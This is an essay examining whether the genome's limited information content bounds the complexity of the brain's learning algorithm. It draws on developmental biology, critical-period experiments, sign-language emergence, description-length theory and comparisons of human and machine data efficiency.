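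The biologist PZ Myers replied angrily in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, calling the claim that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He wrote that the genome supplies molecular tools and some conditional logic, and that the brain emerges from barely understood interactions among cells. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and he argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain from it. His example was RHEB, a small protein that helps control cell growth. Researchers learned its function by altering proteins and watching the effects on others, and they could not have calculated it from RHEB's sequence.

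Kurzweil replied that he had predicted success within two decades, not one. He said he had never proposed reconstructing the brain from DNA, and had mentioned the genome only to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with one module of the cerebellum occurring about ten billion times.

Myers (2010) argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the size of an initial seed of information puts no upper limit on the complexity of the result if later interactions add more information. In his analogy, counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information went into Microsoft Word.

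Kurzweil was right that a small genome rules out some very large estimates of the size of the brain's design, but his estimate of a million lines of code doesn't follow. He guessed that half of the genome's information was for the brain, and his figure for the whole genome's useful content had changed from the 23 million bytes he gave in an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He also compared compressed data with ordinary source code, which usually shrinks several-fold under compression, so 25 million compressed bytes would be more like a few million lines. More importantly, he didn't ask what it would take for a computer to do the work of a cell.

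Myers made worse mistakes about information. The chip analogy fails because people outside the chip wrote Microsoft Word. Signals between cells that grew from the same genome have no outside author, and in a deterministic process they add almost nothing to the description length. Only chance and the environment can add much. Myers also claimed that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes. He seems to have assigned one byte to each of the protein's 184 amino acids and divided by 16, Kurzweil's compression ratio (800 to 50). But Kurzweil's saving came mainly from repeats elsewhere in the genome. RHEB's own code takes up 138 bytes, at three DNA letters per amino acid and 2 bits per letter, and would probably not shrink much.

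Myers had the better case about the labour involved. He correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with him in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), but found him too harsh. Novella noted that Myers and Kurzweil agreed that no one could reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. He also disputed the argument from repetition, since each copy of a module can have its own meaningful connections to other regions. He wrote that the primary visual cortex has a fairly regular grid, but that nobody knows what pattern of connections represents a word.

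### The machine that reads the code

Kurzweil left out what the earlier inequality called K(E), the description of everything a growing body draws on. Part of it is the cost of changing machines, because description length depends on the machine that runs the description. For two general-purpose machines,

K_computer(x) ≤ K_cell(x) + r

where r is the length of a program that makes the computer imitate the cell. The value of r is the same for every x, so theorists can usually ignore it when x is very long. They can't do so for one particular genome with 60 to 85 megabytes of functional DNA, since r might be larger than that. In the extreme case, an engineer could build a machine that produces a complete brain in response to a single bit. The bit would be no evidence that brains are simple.

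Cells are unlikely to be rigged in that way. The same physics and chemistry produce oak trees, livers and flies, and the inherited difference between a fly and a person is mostly in their DNA. The basic laws of physics also fit in a few pages, so r could be small in principle. But a program that applied those laws to every atom of an embryo would never finish on any real computer.

Faster simulators rely on shortcuts that take up storage space. AlphaFold, the program DeepMind used to largely solve protein shape prediction in 2020, has about 93 million parameters. At 4 bytes each, they fill about 370 megabytes, several times as much as all the functional DNA, and they replace only one of the many steps in growth. A smaller program might do the same job, but nobody knows how small. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how much self-organising physics contributes to an embryo's development.

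### Egg, womb and epigenome

Byrnes's reply that the genome itself specifies the machinery of the cell and the womb has a logical gap, because cells could also pass on information that is absent from the DNA. Compilers can do something similar. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an older copy of the compiler to make a new one. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can pass a hidden instruction to its successors this way, even though the instruction appears nowhere in the source code. The gap in Byrnes's reply matters only if cells pass on enough of this kind of information.

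The egg contributes proteins that start reading the genome, but the mother's genome specified them, as Mitchell and Cheney note. The egg must also contain a working version of the genetic code, the table that matches each three-letter DNA sequence with an amino acid or a stop signal. The table has 64 entries with 21 possible meanings each, which is about 281 bits, or 35 bytes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have their own DNA, which holds about 4 kilobytes.

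The epigenome is the set of chemical marks on DNA and its packaging that affect which genes are active. The best-known mark can occur at about 28 million places in one copy of the human genome. Recording whether it is present at each place would take 3.5 megabytes, which is an upper limit for this kind of mark. Parents probably pass on far less than that independently of their DNA, because an embryo erases most of these marks soon after fertilisation. Other marks would add something, and biologists may still find more.

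A brain needs a womb to grow, but the womb needn't supply much design information. It provides food, oxygen, warmth and hormones, and a failure in any of these can damage the brain. If the details of a particular womb shaped the learning algorithm, children born to surrogate mothers should learn in noticeably different ways, and they don't. Because all surrogates are human, this doesn't rule out a contribution that every human womb makes. But the instructions for building a womb are in the human genome, which the argument already counts.

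Byrnes's reply therefore holds up well on length, since nothing known about eggs, wombs or inherited marks would add more than a few megabytes. But the reply doesn't reduce r, because a computer still has to simulate the chemistry that lets this machinery work. It also doesn't make growth any faster to simulate.

### Skipping growth

Engineers can leave out protein folding and cell migration if they can write down the finished wiring rule. Shuvaev and colleagues did this with a genomic network that calculated connection strengths directly from the neurons' labels.

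The fly's eye is a good case for this approach. All axons of one type move in the same direction and by the same distance across the grid. If a bundle arrives at position (x, y), its axon of type k ends up at

(x + a_k, y + b_k)

Six pairs of small numbers, mirrored in the other half of the eye, can describe where the 4,800 axons go. A computer can apply this formula in a fraction of a second, whereas the fly takes about twenty hours to sort its axons. Anatomists had worked out the map by 1967 by studying adult flies instead of DNA, long before anyone filmed the axons growing.

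In *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks*, Bauer, Zubler and colleagues (2014) simulated the growth of a basic cortical circuit from a single cell. The cell divides, and its descendants migrate and connect to form a "winner-take-all" network, in which the neurons with the strongest input suppress the rest. The simulation is an impressive demonstration of growth, but a programmer can write such a network in a few lines.

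In both cases, someone can state the rule using only features of the finished network, without describing how it grew. That isn't always possible. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that repeated cell division leaves gradients of gene activity across the brain, and that long-distance axons follow these gradients. "Follow this gradient" is a short instruction, but the gradient exists only because of the order in which the cells divided. To use it, an engineer would have to simulate the divisions or find another compact set of coordinates. Listing every connection instead would take about 10 terabytes for a mouse brain.

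Even if the learning rule is separable, someone still has to find it. Researchers who study the fly's eye know what the circuit is for, so they can tell that the order of the axon ends around each group is a by-product. Nobody can yet do this for the cortex, where any given feature might be essential to learning or just a by-product of how the tissue grew. I think this is a more serious obstacle than protein folding, because faster computers alone won't remove it.

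Growth is hardest to skip where it overlaps with learning. Hiesinger describes waves of activity that sweep through the brain and change its connections before any signals arrive from the senses. An engineer could imitate these by first training a network on artificial signals. But the genetic program keeps changing the brain through childhood, and some abilities never develop properly unless the right experience comes during a limited period. If people learn efficiently partly because of that timing, the engineer would need the schedule of later changes, and the sights, sounds and speech it depends on, as well as a rule for wiring a newborn's brain.

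## What the environment adds to the genome

A brain keeps developing long after birth, in a world the genome doesn't have to describe. Some critics of the genome-size argument object that an engineer who copied only the genome's contribution would therefore have an incomplete design.

### What a chick learns from a hen

Soon after hatching, chicks and ducklings learn to recognise their mother and then stay close to her, which biologists call filial imprinting. A popular summary of the rule is "follow the first large moving thing you see". It would take a line or two in a programming language that already had functions for detecting size and motion. The chick learns much more than the rule specifies, because it comes to know one particular hen from many angles, though no gene contains a picture of her. The rule works because a hen is almost always there when the egg hatches.

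Conditional description length makes this precise. Let x be what the chick comes to know about its mother, and let y be everything it sees in its first days. K(x) is large, but K(x | y), which treats y as given, is little more than the length of the rule. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) mentions that computer scientists also call a program's inputs environments, and here the input y does come from the chick's environment.

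The saving, K(x) − K(x | y), is roughly the information that x and y share. The environment can therefore greatly reduce the information the genome must supply for a picture of a hen, but it can't reduce it at all for a feature of the brain that has no counterpart outside the brain.

Real chicks follow a more complicated rule than the popular summary suggests. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that chicks with no visual experience prefer objects with a head and neck, and especially the normal arrangement of eyes and mouth. They will approach a stuffed polecat as well as a stuffed hen. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports a similar preference for the way animals move, even when the animal is a cat. Chicks also have an inborn way of gathering data. After about 15 minutes with an object, they briefly prefer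 something slightly different, and after an hour they go back to the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this leads a chick to look at its mother from new angles. Each preference needs its own detector, so the genome has to encode more than one line of code, but it still doesn't have to encode a description of the hen.

The same reasoning applies to people. Let X be an adult's brain, W everything that person has experienced, and E, as before, everything the growing body draws on. Leaving chance aside,

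K(X) ≤ |G| + K(E) + K(W) + c

W includes every conversation and every book, so the size of the genome puts no useful limit on the complexity of an adult mind. The genome-size argument is about the learning algorithm, A, which may need much less. If W_A is the experience without which the algorithm itself would not form, then

K(A) ≤ |G| + K(E) + K(W_A) + c

The objection matters for AI to the extent that W_A is large, or hard to supply.

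### The world as a library

Some people take the objection further and compare the environment to an enormous software library, whose functions the genome can call without containing them. Suppose parents in every generation show their children pictures of bears. A gene that makes children look where their parents point would then give everyone the concept of a bear, using very few bits. Most people would call this learning, but one could equally call the gene a compressed encoding of "bear", because a child in that world could hardly have learned anything else.

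On this view, the genome can also encode instructions that act on circuits the brain has already learned. These might cause one region to copy a circuit learned in another, or join half of one circuit to half of another. Learned circuits probably contain many reusable parts, so a few such instructions could specify an intricate design.

One reply is that the genomic bottleneck lets the genome supply only a head start and some guidance about what to learn. Another is that a brain is useless until it has been taught for a long time, much like a language model before training. Neither reply really contradicts the library view, which already assumes that the world supplies most of the information. The disagreement is partly about whether to call the outcome learned or encoded.

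Fear of snakes shows why that question has no simple answer. In the 1980s the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited videos of other monkeys reacting with terror. The monkeys who watched learned to fear toy snakes and toy crocodiles, but not flowers or a toy rabbit, although the terror in the videos was the same. The monkeys' genome evidently makes some fears easy to acquire, and older monkeys' reactions trigger them.

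A more serious difficulty for the library view is explaining how the genome locates the functions it calls. Before a brain has learned anything, nobody can tell which of its neurons will come to represent bears, and those neurons probably differ from person to person. Genes can target a region or a type of cell, but they can't directly pick out a learned concept. The flinch circuit that Byrnes and Marblestone describe avoids this problem by training a predictor, which learns which concepts are relevant.

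The genome may also contain instructions for passing what one brain region has learned to another. No known mechanism reads out the synapses of one region and writes them into another, but one region can train another. When young zebra finches adjust their song, a circuit involving the basal ganglia makes the correction first, and the main song pathway takes it over within about a day. Instructions for such transfers would be part of the genome, so they would fall within the limit on what it contributes. An engineer would then need the brain's schedule of transfers as well as its basic learning rule.

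### Taking experience away

The environment's contribution is easy to miss when nearly everyone has the same environment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* makes this point about butterflies. If the relevant surroundings are almost identical for all butterflies, the information they supply won't show up in the differences between butterflies, so researchers have to remove part of those surroundings to detect it.

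In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in kittens, which let in diffuse light but hid the shapes of objects (Wiesel, 1981, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*). After three months the kittens were blind in that eye. The eye and the relay station between eye and cortex still worked, but most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. In one early count, according to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, 1 cell in 84 responded to the eye that had been shut. The same treatment had no such effect on adult cats.

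The pair later repeated the experiment on monkeys of different ages. Each row below describes one animal.

| Age at closure | Time closed | Effect on the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Nearly all cells respond only to the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift towards the open eye, but less than at 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift |
| 6 years | 18 months | No obvious change |

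Before six weeks of age, closing a monkey's eye for a few days was enough to cause harm. One monkey had an eye shut from day 21 to day 30 and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but vision in that eye remained less than half as sharp, and most of its cortical cells still did not respond to it. Wiesel called the window in which this can happen the critical period. It lasts three or four months in cats and perhaps five to ten years in people, which would explain why children with cataracts need surgery early.

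The visual cortex does not appear to start as a blank sheet, although these results are sometimes taken as proof that it does. In other experiments in the series, Hubel and Wiesel found that cells develop a preference for lines at particular angles, and the ability to respond to both eyes, without visual experience. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half the cells still responded to both, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the two never worked together, nearly all the cells came to respond to only one. The two eyes apparently compete for space in the cortex, and an eye without clear images loses space to the other.

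So normal development requires experience but takes little information from it. A kitten's cortex needs clear images in both eyes at the same time, but this requirement can be described in a sentence, and almost any room with edges and objects in it will meet it.

### Experience before birth

The genome can also make some of its own training data. Mammals can't see anything useful in the womb, yet their retinas fire spontaneously in waves that travel from cell to cell. Neighbouring cells fire together, as they would if an edge were passing across the eye. The first evidence of this spontaneous activity came from recordings in rat pups still attached to the umbilical cord. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* suggests that the waves evolved as a substitute for the visual experience that young fish and frogs get in open water.

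In at least one case, retinal waves affect mouse development more than early sight does. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that retinal cells almost lost their selectivity for horizontal motion in mice that lacked the usual waves during the first week after birth. Raising normal mice without visual experience made little difference. The researchers tested several likely mechanisms, but none explained the effect, so how the waves produce it is unknown.

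It is also unclear how much the pattern of the waves matters. Many experiments that disrupted the waves also disrupted the wiring between eye and brain. But *Eye-specific retinogeniculate segregation proceeds normally following disruption of patterned spontaneous retinal activity* reports that the connections from the two eyes separated normally even though the pattern was disturbed. Some of the waves' effects may therefore need only activity, whatever its pattern, and that would carry hardly any information.

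In either case, the waves reduce what the outside world has to supply, and a short program could probably generate artificial signals to replace them. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* reports that the retinal waves occur about once a minute during one stage of mouse development.

### Expected and incidental experience

In 1987, William Greenough and his colleagues proposed a distinction that helps separate W_A from the rest of W. Experience-expectant development relies on things that nearly every member of the species has encountered throughout its evolution, such as edges or the sound of speech. The brain first grows more synapses than it will keep, and experience determines which survive. Experience-dependent development stores what a particular individual encounters, such as the layout of a neighbourhood. The brain forms new synapses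 for this as needed, at any age. Rats that Greenough's group raised with toys and companions had roughly a fifth more synapses per neuron in part of the visual cortex than rats raised alone in bare cages.

W_A is more likely to be found in expected experience, since evolution could come to rely on it. Much of what a person knows about physics or their family is experience-dependent, and an engineer can treat it as training data. The boundary is imperfect, since learning to read changes how people remember and reason even though it is incidental in evolutionary terms, writing being only about five thousand years old.

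### Does the genome hold the information at all?

Developmental systems theory rejects the division of information between genome and environment used so far. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), Susan Oyama argued that the information for building an organism arises during development, through the interaction of genes, cells and surroundings, and doesn't exist anywhere beforehand. On her view, it therefore makes no sense to ask how much of it the genome contains.

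Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray supported this view in the 1990s with an argument from symmetry. Biologists say that genes carry information about a body because, with the environment held constant, different genes produce different bodies. But one can also hold the genes constant and vary the environment. In many turtle species, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg hatches as a male or a female. By the same definition, temperature carries information about the turtle, and the genome is one developmental resource among many.

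The usual answer is that causes differ in how finely they control their effects. Nest temperature selects between two sexes, which is about one bit. A stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long has 4^1000 possible sequences, and a large share of them would produce different proteins. The biologist John Maynard Smith added that natural selection has shaped DNA, but not gravity, for its effects on the body. Defenders of developmental systems theory respond that animals also inherit nests, burrows and songs, and that selection can act on those too.

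The answer from fine control works well for eggs and wombs but much less well for brains, because what a child hears and sees can vary in at least as many ways as DNA can, and the brain's wiring closely follows that variation. With the same genome, a baby could grow up speaking Japanese or Spanish. Oyama, Griffiths and Gray are right that no one should describe an adult mind as encoded by the genome.

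The environment's contributions don't show that the learning algorithm is complicated. Children in Tokyo and Lima learn very different things, apparently in much the same way, so whatever the algorithm takes from the environment must be common to both cities. An engineer also doesn't need to decide whether the genome or the environment deserves the credit. The genome's length still limits what it can contribute, whatever one calls that contribution, and the remaining task is to find out what the environment adds.

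### Growing up without sight or sound

People who lack a major sense offer a test of how much sensory input the brain needs. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, compared with about 30,000 in each auditory nerve, so a child who is blind from birth misses a very large part of the usual input. Such children still learn to talk, reason and do mathematics, and they learn much of the vocabulary of sight. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl named Kelli, who raised her hands when told to "look up", whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. Kelli had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" from her own way of exploring.

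Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn language at about the same age as hearing children, and deaf people on average score close to hearing people on non-verbal intelligence tests. General intelligence therefore doesn't depend on any one of these channels. The effect of losing both sight and hearing is harder to judge. Helen Keller became a celebrated writer, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and many children who are deaf and blind from birth also have brain damage.

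Language seems to matter more than the amount of sensory data. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and before they had access to schools or cochlear implants, some grew up without a full language. Their normal sight gave them far more sensory data than a blind child gets. Yet people who first learn a sign language after childhood rarely master its grammar, even after decades of use.

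Children who have no full language to learn from can develop one together. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and used gestures they had invented at home. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success. But the children combined their gestures in the playground and on the buses, and within a few years they had developed the beginnings of Nicaraguan Sign Language.

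The children who arrived later changed it. Ann Senghas and her colleagues asked signers from successive age groups to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. The oldest signers mostly made a single movement that showed rolling and descending together, as hearing people do when they gesture. Younger signers usually made one sign for rolling followed by another for descending. They had split the event into parts they could reuse in other sentences. No adult had shown them how, so this structure came from the learners.

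That is good evidence that the environment doesn't need to contain everything a child ends up knowing. It doesn't show that a child could manage alone, because deaf children who invent gestures within a hearing family never get as far as the Managua pupils did. Some ways of thinking may also depend on language that earlier speakers developed. When Jennie Pyers and Senghas tested whether signers could predict how someone with a mistaken belief would act, adults from the first group did worse than younger signers. Two years later the adults had improved, after learning more signs for thinking and knowing. The groups were small, but the result suggests that W_A could include a language, or at least other minds to build one with.

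### Supplying the environment to a machine

Learning to see can require only a very simple environment. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) started from an earlier experiment on 35 chicks. Each chick spent its first week in a chamber whose only object was a shape on a screen, rotating back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks could recognise the shape from 11 new ranges of angles. The team rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around them, and trained neural networks on 10,000 of the resulting images.

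The networks then distinguished the shape from an unfamiliar one with an accuracy of 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the learning method, where guessing would score 50%. Part of this accuracy came from their inborn layout, since untrained networks already scored 60% with 10 layers and 76% with 34. Training helped the small networks most, and one 10-layer network reached 89%.

The comparison somewhat favors the networks. To measure what they had learned, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labeled views from 11 of the 12 ranges. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. When the researchers limited the classifier to one range as well, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. The experiment shows that a chick's first week provides enough experience for a fairly ordinary learner to learn from, and that a game engine can produce that experience. It doesn't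 show that these networks learn as efficiently as a chick.

Surroundings that are easy to provide still have to be of the right kind. Pandey and colleagues note that chicks form distorted representations if the first object they see moves too fast. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Ordinary video has both smooth motion and surfaces, so an engineer can easily meet these requirements once someone has identified them.

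Interaction may be harder to provide than recorded data. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens with a small carousel, so that one walked while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the walkers learned to judge depth normally, although the riders caught up after two days of moving about freely. Patricia Kuhl's group found that American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds in twelve sessions with a live speaker, but learned nothing from recordings of the same material. If a brain-like machine had the same needs, it would need more than recorded data: a body, real or simulated, and perhaps people who respond to it.

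A machine might not have the same needs, though. Babies may ignore a recording because their instincts direct their attention to people, whereas a programmer can make a machine attend to anything. Language models have learned grammar and much else from recorded text, without a caregiver. But they train on far more language than a child hears, so interaction may still be part of what makes children efficient.

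Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a machine with human-level intelligence could train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He bases this estimate mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and it leaves out the computing needed to simulate a world to learn in. A convincing simulation of physical objects, let alone of parents and playmates, could need much more computing than the learner itself. Using real robots and human teachers would avoid the simulation but limit the machine to learning at real-world speed, so a sudden jump could instead take several years.

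Even that would be largely a one-time effort, because engineers can copy a trained machine, whereas every child has to grow up separately. Much of the culture that people learn in school is also already in digital form. The environment is therefore a serious obstacle to premise 5 only if early interaction is both essential and hard to simulate. Evidence from blind and deaf people suggests that at least the exact sensory form of that interaction is flexible.

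## How much learning a small innate prior can save

Children learn to talk, reason and handle objects from far less data than today's AI systems need. If people inherit whatever makes the difference, it has to fit into the functional part of the genome, which holds 60 to 85 megabytes at most. It isn't obvious that this is enough information to replace so much learning from experience.

### Two hundred million words

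In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel compared how much language people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), between 50,000 and about a million times as much.

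Patel rejects the common explanation that evolution did most of people's training in advance, because a trained model's parameters take up terabytes and the genome has no room for them. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and reward functions, while the equivalent of training still happens within each lifetime. He adds that a head start wouldn't explain why models learn slowly even after training. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new skill.

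Other writers think that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move, whereas a network usually starts from random weights. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer makes a related objection to treating such networks as evidence against innate knowledge, since training from random weights assumes a blank slate instead of testing for one. Trained language models can also learn quickly, and can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, much as a child who knows what a horse is can learn what a zebra is by seeing one.

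This correction is fair, but it doesn't remove the gap. A matched test would give a machine eighteen years of varied experience and then 30 hours of driving lessons, and no known algorithm seems able to learn to drive that way.

Counting sensory data doesn't close the gap either. By one estimate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes, several times the size of a large open model's training text, but people who are blind from birth learn to reason without any of that visual data.

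Brain size is a more promising explanation, because larger networks need less data to reach the same level of skill. Researchers have fitted this relationship with formulas such as

loss = L₀ + p/N^a + q/D^b

where loss measures prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a was about 0.34 and b about 0.28. An infinitely large network would have no error from the term in N, so it could reach the same loss with less data. Compared with the most economical mix of size and data, it would need less by a factor of

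(1 + b/a)^(1/b) ≈ 8.5

Patel puts the factor at about ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more. The formula only describes networks like today's, and a brain could follow a different one. Patel concludes this too, but it means that size alone doesn't explain the gap.

The last candidate is model-based learning, in which a system learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises using those predictions. EfficientZero V2, a program of this type, scored above the human average across 26 Atari games after two hours of play, though people beat it on 11 of them. Such systems need less data because they do more computing for each real experience. Brains may well do something similar, and the code for it could be short.

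### The most an ideal learner could save

We can state Patel's point about storage more exactly if we first define a measure of prediction error. Suppose a learner reads a text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its surprise at the actual next word is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that word, so the surprise is 1 bit if the probability was 1/2 and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. The learner's total loss is the sum of these surprises.

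In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that combines the predictions of every possible program. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for more, and programs lose influence when they predict badly. Its loss has a limit, which follows in three steps:

1. Take any particular learner R, whose shortest program is K(R) bits long, and let R(x) be the probability it gives to a whole text x.
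2. The ideal learner's mixture includes R with a weight of 2^−K(R), and the other programs can only add to the total. The probability M(x) that the ideal learner gives to the text therefore obeys M(x) ≥ 2^−K(R) × R(x).
3. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the inequality round: −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ R(x) + K(R).

The ideal learner's total loss therefore exceeds R's by at most R's description length, however long the text is. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) shows that hardly any other choice of weights could give a better guarantee. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) works through the algebra for the case where R's predictions are the true probabilities.

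Now let R be a newborn child, with everything the child inherits for learning. Yudkowsky's guess of 7.5 megabytes for the brain's share of the genome is 60 million bits. A good predictor of English still faces about 6 bits of surprise per word, so 60 million bits is the surprise in some 10 million words, or about ten months of listening at Patel's rate. With the better-supported ceiling of 60 to 85 megabytes, the figure rises to between 80 and 113 million words, which is still only about half of what a person meets by adulthood. (All these figures leave out whatever a computer would need in order to read the genome's code.)

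The ideal learner might do slightly worse than the child for years, for example by 0.3 bits a word over 200 million words, rather than catching up after 10 million. But the total shortfall would still be small. If this were the right way to value inherited information, it could never make up for trillions of words, and machines would need that many because of how they learn.

### A key of 128 bits

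No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because it has to consider every program, including those that never finish. For a real learner, which has limited computing power, a few inherited bits can save far more learning than the bound allows.

The clearest example is encryption. A cipher can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a practically endless stream of ones and zeros, and anyone with the key can run the cipher and predict every bit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that without the key, a stream from a strong cipher looks completely random to any observer with a realistic amount of computing, whatever algorithm the observer uses. More data doesn't help. Trying all 2^128 keys would take about 11 trillion years on a machine that tested a billion billion every second.

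Suppose that every learner knows how the cipher works and has to predict a trillion bits of the stream. The total losses are then:

| Learner | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | 0 bits | At most 128 bits |
| Any realistic amount of computing | 0 bits | About a trillion bits |

Knowing the key saves an ideal learner at most 128 bits of surprise, but in this example it saves a realistic learner a trillion bits, and that saving grows with the length of the stream.

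The example assumes that unbreakable ciphers of this kind exist, which nobody has proved. Evolution also could not have put such a key in the genome, because natural selection works by keeping small improvements, and a key with 127 correct bits predicts the stream no better than a random guess. So the example removes the upper limit on what a short prior might save, but it is not evidence that human priors save a lot.

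Finzi and colleagues give a more natural example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The rules of these games are short, and so is the algorithm, which learns by playing against itself. By the usual measures of information, the trained network therefore contains almost nothing new, yet it plays better than any person. It gained this skill through a great deal of computing. An inherited prior could also store results like these in few bits, so that each new learner would not have to find them again.

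*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that, even with unlimited time and data, a program must be roughly n bits long to be able to learn to predict every computable sequence with a description length of up to n bits. A compact learner therefore can't be good at everything, and it has to rely on assumptions that happen to suit its surroundings.

### One line of code

Engineers have for decades built a short and very useful prior into networks that recognise images by using convolutional layers. An ordinary layer connects every input to every output and gives each connection its own weight, which takes 614,656 weights for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and an output of the same size. A convolutional layer slides one small detector across the whole picture. If the detector covers 5 by 5 pixels, the layer has 25 weights, which it uses at every position.

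This weight sharing amounts to assuming that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. An ordinary layer must learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the picture, while a convolutional layer learns it once. In a library such as PyTorch, a programmer can switch from one to the other by changing a single line, and writing out the convolution in full takes only a few loops.

The assumption helps less as the learner gets more data. In 2020 Google researchers tested a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million pictures, but it matched or beat them once the training set grew to between 14 million and 300 million. In the convolutional networks, an assumption that takes one line of code had substituted for many millions of training pictures.

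A genome can't encode this trick directly, because every synapse is a separate physical object and can't share its strength with another. It could specify similar circuits for every point of the visual field, but each circuit would have to learn separately.

### What players bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge by changing a game so that this knowledge no longer helped. They designed a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or rules, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

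| Version | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same background, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
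| All these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

Dubey and colleagues tried a learning program on a smaller game. Most of the changes hardly affected it, because it lacked the knowledge those changes made useless. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many moves. The researchers attributed this to the program's convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

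But familiar cues explain only part of the human advantage. People finished another small game in about 3,000 key presses, and in about 6,500 after the researchers redrew it with unfamiliar graphics. The program needed about 4 million for either version, so people were still some 600 times more efficient on the redrawn one. They still knew that games have goals, that things fall and that arrow keys move the figure.

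It is also unclear how much of this knowledge people inherit. Some of it, such as the fact that keys open doors, must be learned. The most useful cue in the game was that distinct objects are worth investigating, and babies have a basic notion of objects by two months. They learn to group things by similarity a little later, and to recognise particular objects quickly only at about 18 months or more. Dubey and colleagues noticed that this order roughly matches how much each cue mattered in the game. The match could mean that the most valuable priors are inborn, but it is just as consistent with babies learning them early.

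Prior knowledge can also do harm. In another of their games, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much.

### Building the knowledge in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some of the knowledge that people bring to games. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various classes, that some may chase or avoid others, and that objects affect each other only when they touch. It works out which rules could explain what has happened so far. If it hasn't yet learned what happens when two kinds of object touch, it makes a plan to find out.

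The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, which showed every object as a plain coloured block. They measured efficiency by combining how many levels a player won with how quickly. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep-learning program without EMPA's assumptions was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

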